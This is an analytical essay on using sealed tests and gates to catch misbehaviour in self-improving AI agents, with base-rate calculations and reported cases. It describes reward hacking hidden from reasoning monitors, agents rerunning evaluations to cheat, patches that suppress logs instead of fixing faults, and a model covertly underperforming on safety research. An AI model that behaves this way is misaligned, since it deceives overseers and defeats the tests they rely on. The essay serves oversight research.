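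A sealed audit set can provide the missing measure, but its tasks can't then be used to improve the agent. Drawing the audit from a different source than the gate also helps. In the CHASE experiments, HarnessEvolve scored highest of five methods, at 69.3%, on 76 sealed questions from the original OfficeQA benchmark. On 90 questions about a different collection of documents, it scored lowest, at 24.1%, below even the unmodified harness at 27.0%. The difference from the unmodified harness could be chance, but HarnessEvolve's 6.3-point deficit to CHASE on those questions was statistically significant.

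## What changes when the hidden test looks for misbehaviour?

A test for misbehaviour is most reliable when a gate uses it only to accept or reject finished candidates. If training rewards a model for passing the test, the model may learn to pass it while still misbehaving. The same thing can happen in a gated loop if the proposer learns from which candidates the gate rejects.

Misbehaviour here means conduct such as lying to users, tampering with tests or exceeding the limits of a task. A gate that scores only performance may change such conduct by accident. For example, AIDE²'s reward hacking fell even though its gate never measured it. To control misbehaviour, the gate needs a separate test for it, such as staged situations that tempt the agent to cheat.

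### Training against a test or selecting with it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the difference with an invented example. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, one that behaves as its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, though a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass.

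Suppose the developer trains the model with a penalty for failing the test. Training adjusts the model in many small steps, each of which tends to reduce the penalty. The nearest model that passes is probably still misaligned, so MacDermott expects the chance of getting an aligned model to stay at about 10%.

Now suppose the developer trains without the test, runs it once at the end, and discards any model that fails. Of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models and 90 produce misaligned ones. Nine models from each group pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

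MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. Someone who can translate it on the spot probably speaks French. If a poster announces the sentence and a prize in advance, anyone can look up the translation.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a real case of the first kind, a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's longer safety report. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable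 run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed about level.

The penalty changed the model itself during training. No gate chose between finished models, so the result doesn't show that a gate would have the same effect. The run was also small and didn't contribute to any production model.

A developer can apply such pressure accidentally. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. A team that reserves a test for selection therefore has to check that no part of training uses it.

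Some people dispute that training against such a test is a mistake. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already include many rough measures of alignment. On this view, developers should train on some measures and hold others back, partly so that they can still measure alignment.

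### How many accepted candidates misbehave?

The reliability of a pass depends on how common misbehaviour was among the candidates. Let b be the share of candidates that misbehave, m the chance that the test misses a misbehaving one, and f the chance that it rejects a good one. The share of accepted candidates that misbehave is

bm / [bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

Suppose 20% of candidates misbehave, and the test catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 of the 200 misbehaving ones pass, along with 760 of the 800 good ones, so about 2.6% of those that pass misbehave. The table shows the results of the same test when misbehaviour is more common.

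| Candidates that misbehave | Accepted candidates that misbehave | Average number tested per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 48.6% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 91.2% | 9.2 |

If the candidates are independent, these shares are the same however many the gate rejects before one passes, because earlier failures don't affect the next candidate. More retries take time and money, but they don't make the accepted candidate any worse.

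If a second test has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, the misbehaving share of accepted candidates falls from 2.6% to 0.3% in the first row and from 91.2% to 52.3% in the last. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, since two tests that use similar scenarios or the same AI judge will tend to miss the same misbehaviour.

In practice, nobody knows the true share of misbehaving candidates, and one reply to MacDermott makes the related point that ideas for alignment probably succeed or fail together. Suppose the share is equally likely to be 20% or 99%. If the first candidate passes, there is a 13% chance that it misbehaves. That chance rises to 35% if the first pass comes on the second attempt, and to 64% if it comes on the third. Each rejection is evidence that nearly all the candidates are bad, even though retrying doesn't corrupt the test, so a team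 that gets a pass after nine failures should still be worried by those failures.

### When rejections shape the next candidate

A proposer that learns from rejections can also change the test's error rates. Suppose a gate rejects an agent because the agent's log shows that it edited a test file. The proposer could write a patch that stops the agent from editing test files, or one that stops it from logging its edits. If the test relies on the log, both patches will pass.

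If 20% of candidates still misbehave but the test now catches only half of them, 11.6% of those that pass will misbehave, up from 2.6%. If the test catches none, the figure is 20.8%. But if the proposer learns to fix the problem and only 5% of candidates misbehave, 0.6% of those that pass the original test will misbehave. The outcome depends largely on whether real fixes are easier to find than ways of hiding the fault.

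Adaptive dependence can arise even when the proposer intends no deception and learns only which candidates passed. One-bit feedback limits how closely candidates can fit the particular hidden scenarios, but it doesn't help detect misbehaviour that none of those scenarios would provoke.

Companies also learn from rejections. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after tests found problems with deception and with staying within the user's limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. That is sensible, and starting again would be very expensive. But the next version will not be independent of the rejected one, so passing the same tests will be weaker evidence than it would be for a new model.

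A keep-or-revert loop can also accumulate hidden faults, because each candidate builds on the last accepted version. Suppose each accepted edit has a 2.6% chance of adding a fault that the test can't detect, and later edits never remove it. The chance that the current version has at least one such fault is 23% after ten accepted edits and 73% after 50. A Redwood Research post written with Westover and Khandelwal similarly argues that AI systems in general become more likely to be misaligned the more times someone modifies them.

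If the test instead misses faults at random, it will probably catch a fault that the next candidate inherits from the incumbent. But the loop then reverts to the incumbent, which has the same fault, so several rejections in a row for the same misbehaviour are a good reason to retest the incumbent.

### Automated researchers that reduce misbehaviour

Learning from a test doesn't always lead to concealment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train misbehaviour out of small open models. The study covered ten failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried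 each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received the scores.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the measure was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a benchmark with a maximum of 100% has closed half the gap. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test examples, and a monitor rejected any method that trained on benchmark data.

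The experiment combines parts of both of MacDermott's cases, because the benchmark scores didn't directly adjust the model but the agents used them to design the next training method. In the terms used for gates, the benchmarks were a development set with hidden questions.

For each failure, the researchers kept another benchmark secret and used it to choose which leading methods to test further. They then ran Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. Petri served as the audit set because nobody used its results to choose between methods.

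The gains carried over to the secret benchmark, where the highest-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced misbehaviour in almost all the Petri comparisons. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

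This is encouraging evidence that a proposer can learn from misbehaviour scores and find real fixes. But some of the secret benchmarks were not very different from the visible ones. The secret benchmark for power seeking, for example, consisted of other games from one of the visible benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also both Petri's auditor and its judge, and it may have blind spots.

Some of the fixes probably lowered the model's performance. A method failed the capability check only if the fixed model's 95% confidence interval on a benchmark fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, this allowed drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If users care about a ten-point loss, a gate that tests for misbehaviour needs a more precise performance check.

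In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

### Cheating and unknown failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three for its failure, but no other cheating attempt did. No cheating attempt became a reported method.

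Reruns would be more dangerous in a gate for misbehaviour. If a test randomly misses a misbehaving candidate 10% of the time, that candidate has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A rejected candidate shouldn't get a new test just because the proposer resubmits it, though a new candidate may warrant one.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents working on these failures would have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after days of work, which would make each experiment much slower. The researchers also warn that an agent more determined to get a high score might tamper with the evaluation or hide its cheating better.

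A gate has the same difficulty with unknown failures, and it can miss rare ones even when a suitable test exists. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, there is an 82% chance that a 200-run test will not catch it. A 95% chance of catching it at least once requires about 3,000 runs. If the agent works for hours on each task, that many runs may be too expensive to repeat for every candidate.

### Improvements that never reach the gate

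A perfect test can reject harmful proposals, but it can't supply a good one that the proposer withholds. Suppose a proposer could write ten useful patches in 100 rounds but submits only six, along with 94 useless ones. A perfect gate would promote the six and reject the rest, and its log would look just like that of a loop whose proposer was running out of useful patches to write.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of graded items on coding tasks presented as capabilities research, but only about 10% on matched tasks presented as safety research. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically, but its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

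A team could check whether a proposer is withholding effort by giving a second proposer the same incumbent and budget. If the second quickly finds improvements, the first was either less capable or withholding effort. If neither finds any, both may be withholding effort, especially if they come from the same developer.
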